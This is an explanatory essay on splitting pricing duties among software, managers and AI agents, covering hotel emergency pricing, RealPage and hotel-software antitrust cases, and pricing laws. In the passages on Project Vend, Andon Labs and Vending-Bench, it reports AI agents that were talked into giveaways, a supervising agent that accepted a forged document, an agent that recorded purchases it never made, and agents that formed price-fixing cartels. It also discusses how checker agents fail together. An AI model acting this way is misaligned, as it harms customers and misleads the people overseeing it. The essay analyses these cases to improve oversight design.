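The aluminium salespeople charged different prices in similar circumstances, and the customers who paid more had no way of knowing. A hotel manager who can override the software might likewise be more generous or strict from one day to the next. Software has a real advantage in consistency, which is a large part of fairness.

Consistency doesn't remove favouritism, though. Each salesperson's model used the client's identity as an input, so if she had always given her friends a better deal, her model would have learned to do the same. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer say that their method corrects a person's inconsistency over time but not necessarily systematic faults in her pricing.

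Lending shows how serious favouritism can become. Car dealers in the United States often arrange the buyer's loan, and many lenders have let them add a markup of their own choosing to the interest rate. In 2013, federal authorities alleged that Ally, a large car lender, had charged more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers higher dealer markups than white borrowers, for reasons unrelated to their creditworthiness. Ally agreed to pay $98 million. The authorities had to estimate borrowers' race from names and addresses, and critics disputed the method, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

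This can happen even if no individual dealer is prejudiced. If dealers give way to customers who bargain hard, and some groups bargain less or have fewer other offers, those groups will pay more. A hotel manager who lowers the rate for guests who complain will produce the same result. The person responsible for fair treatment could then cause unequal treatment, and nobody looking at the discounts on a screen would see it, because each one would look like a kindness.

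The owner can prevent much of this by letting the manager change the price of a night but not the price for a named guest. During the fires, everyone who books a standard double for January 11 pays the same reduced rate, including guests who didn't think to ask. The manager loses the chance to help one family in particular trouble, but the owner could give her a small, separate fund for such cases and check who receives money from it.

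### Pay, power and time

An override protects guests only if the manager's job lets her use it, and her pay can discourage her. If she earns a 2% bonus on revenue and the hotel is full, lowering the price from $260 to $220 reduces revenue by $2,000 a night and her bonus by $40. Over a 30-night emergency, obeying the law costs her $1,200. A flat salary removes this cost but gives her no financial reason to examine a price instead of just clicking to accept it. The owner could review a random sample of her decisions and base part of a raise on how well she judged them. This resembles the manager-rated pay in the Pakistani schools and has the same weakness, since it depends on the owner's good judgment.

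She also needs the power to put her price into effect and keep it there. At Zalando, a category manager's proposal takes effect only if a pricing manager, who checks the discount level, approves it. If the hotel's manager needs the consent of someone who answers for revenue, she can only make suggestions. Her price should also stay in place until she removes it, because otherwise the software may restore $260 at its next update.

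Zalando's rule that people can only lower prices would work for most of this job. It would have prevented the pharmacy managers' increases, and it stops anyone from using an override to profit from an emergency. It wouldn't help a guest who has paid full price and later sees the same room discounted, so the manager also needs the power to stop a discount before the hotel publishes it.

The software may offset the manager's override by changing other prices. When Zalando blocked overrides in its second experiment, prices across the whole range fell by about 0.3%, and Huelden and colleagues think the software was balancing the overall price level. If they are right, price cuts by people may also lead the software to charge slightly more for other products. A hotel's software with a monthly revenue target, for example, could make up for Saturday's low price by charging Sunday's guests more.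 The owner can avoid this by lowering the target whenever the manager overrides a price for fairness.

Time is the hardest thing to provide. A manager who spent one minute on each of 1,500 daily prices would need 25 hours a day. Garcia and colleagues mention that some pricing companies let software change prices within a set range and ask for a person's approval outside it. The hotel could let its software move prices freely up to 10% above what guests usually pay, plus any rise in costs. If the software proposes a price above that limit, the old price stays in place until the manager decides. The hotel would still get most of the benefit of frequent changes, and it would keep charging $200 if the manager were asleep when the fires started.

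If the rule stops 20 prices on a normal day, she can spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour. On January 7 it might stop several hundred at once, for every room type and every night that week. She should be able to treat these as one decision, because they have one cause. Approving prices in batches goes wrong when the products have little in common except their place in the catalogue, so that no single judgment fits them all.

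The screen should show the usual price, the change in costs, any legal ceiling and, if known, the reason for the surge in bookings. Setting a different price should take no more effort than accepting the software's. In the hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, it took more work than accepting, which took one click. Similar features have caused legal trouble for RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords.

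Finally, the manager should record a reason whenever she accepts or overrides a price the rule has stopped. If only overrides require a reason, accepting becomes the easy choice again. For January 7 she might write: "Evacuation. No change in our costs. Holding at $200 for all bookings until the order is lifted." An analyst can then keep those nights out of the data the software learns from, and can exempt the override from any test based on profit. The owner can also compare the reasons with what different guests paid. If after six months the owner finds several hundred acceptances that all say "recommended by system", the manager has been accepting prices without reviewing them, and the software has been setting the price alone.

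## Giving the second duty to a separate system

A manager who accepts every price without reading it does no more for guests than a second piece of software would, and the software would be cheaper. So the owner could give fairness or customer relations to a separate system from the one that earns revenue. One design is a checker that compares each proposed price with a written standard and passes or stops it. The other is an AI agent (language-model software that can send messages and take actions) that is instructed to look after guests and would negotiate prices with the agent responsible for revenue.

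### What a checker needs

Suppose the chain's standard allows a price up to 10% above what guests usually pay, plus any rise in costs. A checker would have stopped the $260 rate on January 7 almost immediately. But a checker that only applies this formula is just a price limit in a separate program, and the pricing software may find ways around it, such as keeping the room at $220 but requiring a three-night stay.

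A language model can apply a looser standard, such as "don't take advantage of people in an emergency", and it can read the news about the fires. To find out whether it applies the standard correctly, the owner still needs test cases with agreed answers and a score. Once she adjusts the checker to raise that score, she is managing a numerical proxy for fair treatment, even though she kept this duty away from the pricing software because it was hard to measure.

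She also has to decide what happens when the checker rejects a price. Suppose the checker misses one unfair price in ten. If the pricing software replaces each rejected price with a different unfair one, and the checker's mistakes are unrelated, the chance that an unfair price gets through within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It is safer to keep the old price until a person has reviewed the case.

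The checker must also have the power to stop a price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* discusses a simulated shop where the agent could email management, but management was passive. It concludes that "if escalation cannot change the outcome, it is not oversight".

### One agent for prices and customers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has tried dividing a shop's work between AI agents, though it began with only one. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a single agent ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked it. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, an office messaging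 service. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius had a measurable duty and a hard-to-measure one, and it neglected the measurable one. It only once raised a price because of high demand, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. One employee questioned its 25% staff discount, since 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

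Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too ready to agree to requests. In effect, the training gave the model a second objective that nobody had chosen for the shop. Customers weren't treated fairly, because the discounts went to people who asked for them.

### Adding a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, the company gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash. Seymour set sales targets, and Claudius had to report back to it. In one message, Seymour required its own approval for all financial decisions and ruled out prices with a margin below 50%.

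Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it refused more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole price of an item. Suppose a shop sells everything for $10 and gives 100 discounts of 20% and 20 full refunds in a month, forgoing $400. If discounts then fell by 80% and refunds tripled, it would forgo $640, but an owner who counted only discounts would think the manager had solved the problem.

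The business began to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of the manager. Anthropic had also switched to newer models, improved the instructions, and given Claudius a customer database and a record of what each item had cost. Customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals. With so many changes at once, it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure, closer to a checker than to a manager, that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before quoting them. Prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic.

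A third agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom T-shirts and other merchandise. Anthropic considers it more successful than Seymour, partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's. Claudius could also sell snacks without affecting what Clothius charged for a hat, whereas Claudius and Seymour both had a say in the same prices. Dividing the work by product, as Besanko and colleagues' theory would recommend, worked better than putting two agents in charge of one price. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these are consistent with the idea that separating duties causes trouble when they interact through the price.

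Project Vend is only indirect evidence about fairness, because Seymour's job was to protect profit from an agent that was too generous.

### How two systems fail together

Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. When an engineer asked the shop to fix a price for a large quantity of onions for January delivery, Seymour proposed a contract for 400 pounds, under which one side would pay the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions, but a human colleague did.

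Two systems can also fail together when they rely on the same information. In late 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop in their newsroom. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of one reporter's account, explains that the machine had no sensors, so she recorded the stock herself. Any mistake in her records would have misled both agents.

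Seymour also got news through Claudius, the agent it supervised. According to a passage from the Journal quoted on Hacker News, Claudius passed on a forged document announcing that the board had suspended all profit-making sales and Seymour's power to approve decisions. After discussing it with Claudius, Seymour accepted the document, and everything in the shop was free again.

The hotel's checker could fail in the same way on January 7. Suppose the pricing software proposes 75 unfair prices that day, and in tests the checker catches 90% of unfair prices. If its mistakes are unrelated to the software's, seven or eight unfair prices get through. But suppose 60 of the 75 are unfair only because of the fires, and both systems receive only booking data. The checker then passes all 60, plus one or two of the others. Its test score would still be 90% if the test cases didn't include a fire.

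A checker built on another company's model may avoid some shared faults, but it won't catch those 60 prices without information about the fires. The owner could provide that information fairly cheaply by sending official emergency declarations straight to the checker.

### Shops with divided roles in 2026

Andon Labs now runs whole shops and cafés with AI agents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that each has a lead agent, with others under it for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna, the lead agent at the company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, as in charge of both pricing and customer engagement. So even with several agents, one seems to be responsible for both of the duties that the hotel's owner wants to separate.

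Andon Market would be hard for a checker to monitor. It has no price tags, and customers have to ask Luna for each price by telephone, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). Unless the shop records every answer, a checker can't tell whether Luna quoted two customers the same price for a $28 mug.

Luna's case is also a good reason to store the written standard outside the agent that has to follow it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but first needed to be reminded of a policy it had written.

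Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that an agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. In a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists, one agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. A checker that read those records would have found nothing wrong. However, the agent rejected a forged letter, so some agents may have become harder to fool since the Journal's test.

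Unlike conventional pricing software, an agent built on a language model seems to have something like limited attention. This is a reason to divide its work even if every duty is easy to measure.

### What several copies can achieve

In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) ask what a designer gains by giving copies of one model different instructions and combining their outputs. In their theory, each copy uses a fixed amount of effort to get the highest reward it can. The designer can reward only broad features of the output, which may not capture exactly what she wants.

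One of the theory's examples adapts well to a hotel, although the theory isn't about prices. Suppose the owner wants a memo on each unusual price, with half the effort spent finding out what guests usually pay and half finding out why demand has risen. She can score only how well the memo seems to cover each point. A unit of effort spent on research adds 1 to the score for one point, while a unit spent on polishing the writing adds 0.6 to the score for each.

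An agent that divides its research equally between the two points scores 0.5 on each. If it only polishes, it scores 0.6 on each, so no reward that rises with the two scores will get it to do the research the owner wants. With two agents, she can reward each for one score. Each agent then scores 1 by researching its point and only 0.6 by polishing, so both do research, and she combines the two halves.

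Splitting the work helps here only if a unit of polish adds between 0.5 and 1 to each score. Below 0.5, she could get a single agent to do the research by rewarding it for the lower of its two scores. Above 1, even the specialists would only polish. So a second agent can make up for a mediocre measure of fairness but not for a very bad one.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining outputs from copies of a model can help only if it does at least one of three things: produce something no copy could produce alone, include content that individual copies left out, or escape a limit that constrained their outputs. Keeping only what the copies agree on can remove mistakes that only some of them make, but not mistakes they all make. If the model has no limits on what it can produce, this method never adds anything.

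They also ran a small test in which GPT-4o-mini listed academic papers. They wanted a list divided between complexity theory and macroeconomics, but their instructions used only the broader topics "computer science theory" and "economics". Two copies of the model produced a combined list with 43% of papers on complexity theory and 47% on macroeconomics. The closest result from a single copy was 74% on complexity theory and none on macroeconomics. But when the instructions named the two narrower subjects, one copy produced an even balance. An owner should therefore try writing clearer instructions before adding an agent.

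### Two agents and one price

A room has only one price, so two systems can't each handle a separate part of it, as they could with a memo. At the motel on an ordinary night, an agent responsible for revenue would propose $60, and one responsible for guests would propose no more than $40. If they split the difference, they get $50, which is the best price. On the busy night, they would settle halfway between $80 and $40, at $60, which is also the best price.

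The negotiation finds the best price only because profit and harm curve equally sharply in the example. If harm were twice as large, the best price on the ordinary night would be about $47, but the agents would still meet at $50. During a fire, they would agree on $60 when the best price would be $50, and the night would be worth $2,000 instead of $2,200. The guests' agent should bargain harder when the harm is greater, but to do that it needs an estimate of the harm at each price. An owner who has such an estimate can use it as an internal charge and skip the negotiation.

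The outcome also depends on what the motel charges when the agents disagree. If the default is $60, the revenue agent has no reason to concede anything.

Agents that are supposed to oppose each other may also collude at customers' expense. The evidence comes from simulated competition between firms, so it may not apply to two roles inside one firm. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with rival vending machines, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports price-fixing in 9 of 12 runs with a newer Claude model, Fable 5, compared with 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

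These agents erred in the opposite direction from Claudius. A manager that protects profit margins made some sense for Claudius, but it would be the wrong choice for Fable 5. The owner therefore has to reconsider the second agent's job whenever she changes the first agent's model.

### When a second system beats a person

Volume is the best reason to use a checker. No manager could review the 60,000 prices that the chain sets each day, but a checker can test them all, including those that change overnight. A small business may not need one. Andon Labs said in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its network of vending machines was still small enough for people to monitor almost every customer interaction.

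Consistency is a good reason to use a checker that applies a formula, because the same figures always give the same answer. It is a weaker reason to use an agent built on a language model, because the prices Claudius charged depended partly on who had argued with it. The owner can reduce this risk by preventing guests and the pricing agent from sending messages to the checker.

A person does better than software when the written standard doesn't cover the case, or when the important fact, such as a caller's house having burned down, isn't in the data. But in Sen and Jakkaraju's simulation, having a person follow the software helps less as she has to build on more of its earlier decisions.

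The chain could therefore use the checker to choose which prices the manager reviews. She would also need a way to act when the checker wrongly approves every price, as it might during a fire. A single button that freezes all the hotel's rates would be enough, and she could press it as soon as she noticed the fire.

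## Assigning legal judgment about prices

A price limit, a checker and a freeze button all act on the price, so they can stop a hotel from charging evacuees $260. They can't prevent every breach of the law, because a price that is lawful when a hotel chooses it alone may be unlawful when the hotel and its competitors arrive at it together. Somebody therefore also has to examine how the software sets prices.

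An owner can delegate nearly all of this work to a manager, a lawyer, a supplier or a program, but she generally remains responsible for it, as California's attorney general warned businesses after the fires.

### Why it matters who chose the price

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't forbid a hotel from charging a high price it chose on its own, so anyone who sues under Section 1 has to show an agreement.

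Suppose two 50-room hotels stand on the same street, and each can charge $200 or $180. The table shows one hotel's revenue for a night:

| | Rival charges $200 | Rival charges $180 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel charges $200 | $6,000 | $3,200 |
| Hotel charges $180 | $8,100 | $5,580 |

The hotel earns more at $180 whatever its rival does, so if the two hotels decide separately, both will charge $180. Suppose instead that both hire the same consultant, who sees the bookings at each and advises both to stay at $200. If they follow the advice, each earns $420 more than it would with both at $180, and the extra money comes from the guests. The result is the same if the consultant is software, even if a manager at each hotel reads the recommendation before accepting it.

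In competition law, a firm's decision is independent if the firm makes it independently of its competitors. A hotel may meet this standard even if software sets all its prices from its own bookings and nobody reviews them, while two hotels with conscientious managers may fail it if they share pricing advice. The problem won't show up in revenue, because the shared advice makes both hotels' figures look better.

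### How landlords accepted or rejected a rent

RealPage sells landlords software that recommends rents. It estimates that it controls at least 80% of the American market for such software. The US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025.

The Department of Justice's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that landlords gave RealPage private data, such as the rents in signed leases and how many apartments would soon be empty, and that RealPage used the data to recommend rents to competing landlords. RealPage disputes the allegations.

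According to the complaint, a property manager chose every morning whether to accept the recommended rent for each floor plan, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept many recommendations at once, but had to reject them one at a time and give a specific business reason for each. RealPage told managers that the reason had to be something the software couldn't take into account, such as building work nearby, and that preferring a different price was not enough.

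Her reasons went to a RealPage pricing advisor, or to a RealPage-certified specialist at the landlord. If the advisor disagreed with her, he took the dispute to the landlord's regional manager, who was usually her boss. RealPage described its advisors as part of a system of "checks and balances", but the advisors checked the people who departed from the software's price. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) says the complaint portrays RealPage as the manager of an algorithmic cartel.

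Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations. By default, this feature accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. A $2,000 rent could therefore rise to $2,160 in one week and $2,721 in four weeks without anyone approving it.

The complaint says that RealPage trained its advisors to persuade landlords to switch this feature on and then to widen its limits. If a landlord was reluctant, the advisor would suggest starting with limits of 0%, so that the feature accepted no changes. The advisor then only had to argue for raising the limits.

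The hotel's own rule for automatic changes is safer than RealPage's defaults in one respect, because it measures each change from what guests usually pay. RealPage's defaults measured from the latest rent, so small changes could add up to a large one. The owner would lose this protection if she recalculated the usual price every week from the software's latest prices.

Landlords who used the advisory service also agreed to tie their leasing agents' commissions to revenue growth, and to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy. A leasing agent who thought a rent was too high would therefore have had little reason to argue.

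### What acceptance rates can and can't show

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent is within 1% of it. By this definition, landlords accepted 40 to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. This acceptance rate is weak evidence of independent review, because nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%. If the software recommended $2,000, a manager who "rejected" it usually still charged between $1,900 and $2,100.

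The Department of Justice treats these figures as evidence of influence, but the 85% is weaker evidence than it looks. If most recommendations move the rent by less than 5%, a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would also count towards the 85%. But yesterday's rent may be the result of many earlier recommendations. We therefore can't tell from the acceptance rate alone how much the software influenced the rent.

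The complaint is more useful for showing how limited a review may be. The manager could formally refuse a recommended rent, but refusing took more time, and her boss might hear about it. Even without these obstacles, her review might not have been independent in the legal sense. If the software calculated a rent of $2,060 from competitors' private leases, her decision to accept it would rest on information that they would normally keep from her, even if she thought carefully and decided that the rent was right.

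For a reviewer's judgment to be independent, she needs time, the power to refuse, and a recommendation based on data the firm may lawfully use. Careful review can't make up for unlawful data, because she usually can't tell from a price what data it was based on.

### RealPage's reply and the settlement

RealPage called the allegations baseless and its products legally compliant, according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*. When it settled, it complained of misinformation about its software. It also argued that using aggregated, anonymized private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because the rents in that data are typically lower than advertised rents, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025).

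This could be partly right. If competitors advertise apartments at $2,100 but sign leases at $2,000, software that sees only the advertisements may recommend too high a rent. But the data that would correct this error can also show a landlord that his competitors are nearly full and that he needn't cut his own rent. The settlement doesn't resolve the factual question of which effect was larger.

The Department of Justice proposed the settlement in November 2025, and Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports that a federal judge signed it the following May. RealPage did not have to admit any wrongdoing. Several of the terms correspond closely to the practices in the complaint:

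| Alleged practice | Settlement term |
|---|---|
| The software recommends rents using competitors' current private data | It must use the landlord's own data or public data, with narrow exceptions |
| RealPage trains its models on competitors' private data | That data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
| Automatic acceptance comes with default limits | Each landlord must set its own limits |
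| Rejecting a rent takes more work than accepting it | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede rejection |
| Advisors press landlords to accept | RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting, or its staff for persuading them |
| Recommendations can go above a ceiling based on competitors' rents, but not below the matching floor | Landlords must be able to let them go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |

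The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that several of these terms are meant to make each landlord decide independently. A landlord may still let the software accept its own recommendations without a person approving every rent, provided he has chosen the limits himself.

The settlement also allows landlords to record why they rejected a price. So the hotel's owner can probably keep asking her manager for reasons, particularly if the manager has to explain acceptances too and the reasons don't go to a supplier that also advises competitors.

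Under its settlement with the government, RealPage can't leave compliance to its programmers. For three years, a court-appointed monitor may inspect its code and interview its staff. Its general counsel must certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company is obeying the settlement's rules on data and software features. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government may end it after four.

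RealPage and many landlords have also settled with renters. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved the agreement, according to an October 15 filing. According to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the defendants deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right.

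North Carolina was continuing its own case against RealPage when the judge approved the federal settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The landlords in the government's case have been settling separately, and Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* describes Willow Bridge as the latest to do so. The RealPage case therefore shows what regulators object to and what a large supplier will accept to avoid a trial, but it doesn't establish that the software raised rents.

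### Two rulings on the same hotel software

American courts have reached different results on software used by casino hotels. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued over pricing software supplied by Cendyn. According to Mondaq, they claimed both that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license the software and follow its recommendations, and that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together inflated room rates.

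The first claim alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the supplier is the hub and its contract with each hotel is a spoke. The guests also had to show a rim, an agreement connecting the hotels to one another. The trial court dismissed both claims. The guests appealed only the dismissal of the second, which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld in August 2025.

Brenner (2026) writes in *From The Strip To SCOTUS* that the courts focused on the hotels' freedom to refuse the software's recommendations and override them at any time. In March 2026, the guests asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. They argue that automation, default settings and incentives can influence prices even when recommendations are optional.

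In July 2026, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, let a similar case continue. Guests of Atlantic City casino hotels alleged that the hotels had given Cendyn's software their current private data and accepted its recommendations about 90% of the time. According to Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, they also alleged that the hotels could override the software only in "need and extreme circumstances" and that each hotel received a score for how often it did so. The court held that, if these allegations were true, the power to override did not defeat the claim.

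The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different outcomes to the facts alleged, especially the use of competitors' private data, not to different legal standards. The guests in Las Vegas had also dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, the claim that survived in Atlantic City. A hotel that relies on *Gibson* to argue that an override button makes shared software lawful is reading too much into the ruling.

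The 90% figure is ambiguous on its own. Managers of family-run hotels also copied nearly all large recommendations when they changed a price, and nobody accused them of conspiring. Managers may accept a recommendation because it is good, because they are busy or because they know their competitors will accept theirs. The Atlantic City guests also alleged that room rates rose while occupancy fell. This fits the last explanation better, because a hotel with more empty rooms would normally have a reason to cut its price.

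The Third Circuit ruled only on whether the case could continue. Martino, Weiss and colleagues stress in *United States* that the court didn't determine how the software works or whether anyone broke the law. The court also said that using a pricing algorithm isn't unlawful in itself.

Even so, Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos* explains that the guests did not have to describe how the software used private data before they could see the hotels' documents. So a hotel may face an expensive case even if its supplier kept every customer's data separate. The owner should ask the supplier for proof of this separation before she signs the contract, while he still wants her business.

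Courts don't object to a hotel letting a person or a program set all its prices, but the hotel can't use either to make an agreement that it couldn't lawfully make directly with its competitors. The power to refuse a recommendation is evidence that no such agreement exists, but it is weak evidence if the hotel hardly ever refuses one or is penalized for refusing.

### Laws that create new duties

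California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates common pricing algorithms, which it defines as any method that two or more people or firms use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price. Plaintiffs suing under California's competition law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

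AB 325's definition of a common pricing algorithm doesn't distinguish between private and public data. Suppose a hotel near Los Angeles buys software that collects competitors' advertised rates, and other hotels use it too. The software may well be a common pricing algorithm even though anyone could look up those rates. Using it doesn't by itself break the law, but keeping private data out of the software won't settle every question under AB 325. A lawyer should also consider whether the supplier's methods of discouraging overrides could count as coercion.

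Laws on rent software can be stricter. Since December 2025, New York has restricted software that coordinates rents between landlords. Connecticut's law, in force since January 1, 2026, bars landlords from setting rents with software that uses competitors' private data. Neither law applies to an ordinary hotel room, so a company that owns both hotels and apartments may need different rules for the same software.

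Since November 2025, New York's disclosure law has required covered businesses to tell a customer when an algorithm used personal data to set that customer's price. The notice must read, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The penalty can reach $1,000 per violation.

Software can display the notice on every affected page, but deciding which prices are affected is harder. A rate that rises because the hotel is nearly full doesn't depend on personal data, but a rate based on a guest's browsing history does. The notice also doesn't make the price fair. A guest who reads it learns that the hotel used her data, but not whether she is paying $20 more or less than someone else.

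The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires human oversight, but only for AI it classifies as high-risk. That includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not AI that prices hotel rooms or car insurance. An insurer that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system's design must let them understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

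These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules, and the new date for insurance pricing is December 2, 2027.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve each premium. An insurer could comply with a small team that understands the system, examines unusual results and can switch it off. A large team that clicked to accept every premium would probably not be enough, because its members might lack the understanding or the authority. Britain's rule on insurance renewals primarily limits the price, but it also requires a senior manager to answer for compliance.

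### Dividing the legal work at the hotel chain

The owner of the 40-hotel chain can now divide legal judgment into smaller duties. For most legal questions, a lawyer has to interpret the rule before software can apply it, and somebody has to act when the facts no longer fit the lawyer's interpretation.

| Legal question | A lawyer decides before launch | The software applies | A named person steps in when |
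|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency prices | Which earlier rate counts, and which exceptions apply | A ceiling of $220 | A disaster starts before the official declaration reaches the software |
| Competitors' data | What the supplier collects and what the contract allows | A ban on other hotels' private data | The supplier changes its data, or a competitor suggests comparing rates |
| Personalized prices | Which inputs count as personal data, and where the law applies | The required notice beside each affected price | A booking site drops the notice |
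| Equal treatment | Which traits the law protects, and which inputs could stand in for them | A ban on those inputs | One group pays more and nobody can explain why |

Applying the emergency ceiling can require legal judgment, even though it looks like the easiest rule to write into software. California's rule for hotels starts from the regular rate the hotel advertised just before the emergency, and it allows larger increases for extra costs or for seasonal changes that the hotel regularly schedules. If the hotel had planned to charge $240 that weekend because of an annual festival, a lawyer would have to decide whether the seasonal exception applied. The software should keep to $220 until she decides.

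A data ban has one advantage over a price limit: the owner doesn't have to reconsider it whenever demand changes. Once competitors' private data is removed, the software can choose among the remaining prices without a lawyer reviewing 60,000 of them a day. In this respect, competition law is easier to separate from revenue than fair treatment is. The owner may earn less without the data, but nobody has to weigh revenue against legal risk for each room.

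However, the ban has to cover the right stage, whether training the software or setting prices with it. Software that sets tonight's price using only the chain's own bookings may have been trained on competitors' leases or bookings. RealPage's settlement has separate rules for these two stages, and the chain's contract with its supplier should too. A ban on using a trait can also fail if another input reveals it. For example, software that isn't given a guest's nationality may infer it from her language settings.

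The lawyer's work continues after launch, because suppliers update their software and states pass new laws. The contract should require the supplier to tell the owner before making any change to its data sources. If the supplier refuses, the owner should probably choose another, since her lawyer can't approve a system whose data sources may change without notice.

The named person needs the power to stop the software without asking the revenue manager. She also needs safe prices to return to, such as the last rates the chain approved before the problem began, still subject to any legal ceiling. She will hesitate to stop the software if doing so leaves the hotels with no prices.

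Lost revenue will also put pressure on her not to freeze prices. Suppose each of the 40 hotels takes in $6,000 on an ordinary night, and a one-night freeze costs the chain 2% of its revenue. The next morning's report will show the $4,800 loss but not the lawsuit she may have prevented. If the owner judges her by what her freezes cost, she will soon stop using the button. As with overrides, it is better to pay her a flat salary and judge her by her reasons for each freeze.

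The owner of a family-run hotel will usually have to hold this power herself and call a lawyer when she is unsure. In a chain, one person can hold it for all 40 hotels, with a deputy who has the same authority when that person is asleep or on holiday. The contract with the supplier should name both, so that the supplier's staff act on a call from either without first checking with the revenue department.

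## Checking the division and deciding when to undo it

A named person with the power to stop the software protects guests on a night like January 11, when something has obviously gone wrong. A failure in the division of duties is harder to notice, because the software sets only slightly bad prices each night and revenue may look better than ever. The owner of the 40-hotel chain therefore has to check the arrangement on a schedule, even if no one has complained.

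### Signs in the chain's own records

One sign of failure is a drop in overrides to near zero. Suppose the software refers 20 prices a day to a hotel's manager, who changed four a day in January and none in June. The software may have improved, or she may have stopped checking them. The owner can find out by adding some plainly wrong prices to the list, such as $480 for a $200 room on a quiet Tuesday, after making sure that none can reach a booking site. If the manager catches ten out of ten, she very likely catches at least three-quarters of such mistakes.

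The owner should also compare revenue per stay with what the hotel spends per stay on refunds, upgrades and free nights. She should use figures per stay because a fuller hotel gives more refunds. If revenue per stay rises by 10% and this spending rises by 40%, staff are probably compensating guests for harm that a lower price would have avoided, as they did at the motel.

Complaints may be concentrated at the hotels where the software raised revenue most. Each hotel averages four complaints a month, so any ten hotels should average 40 in total. Chance alone typically makes two such totals differ by about nine. If the ten hotels with the largest revenue gains receive 60 complaints in a month and the ten with the smallest receive 40, with similar numbers of guests, the difference is probably not due to chance alone.

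The last sign appears in meetings and software settings. A hotel misses its revenue target, and somebody raises the threshold above which the software needs approval, or turns the manager's decision into a suggestion. The owner should record every such change, its date and who asked for it.

### The push for volume at Zillow Offers

If Zillow's shareholders are right, its pricing staff lost their authority in this way. Zillow runs an American property website that shows a software estimate of each home's value. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, repaired them and resold them. Zillow expected this business to earn its money mainly from fees. A higher offer to homeowners won more homes, which Zillow could count every day, but it also made losses on resale more likely, and Zillow would discover those months later.

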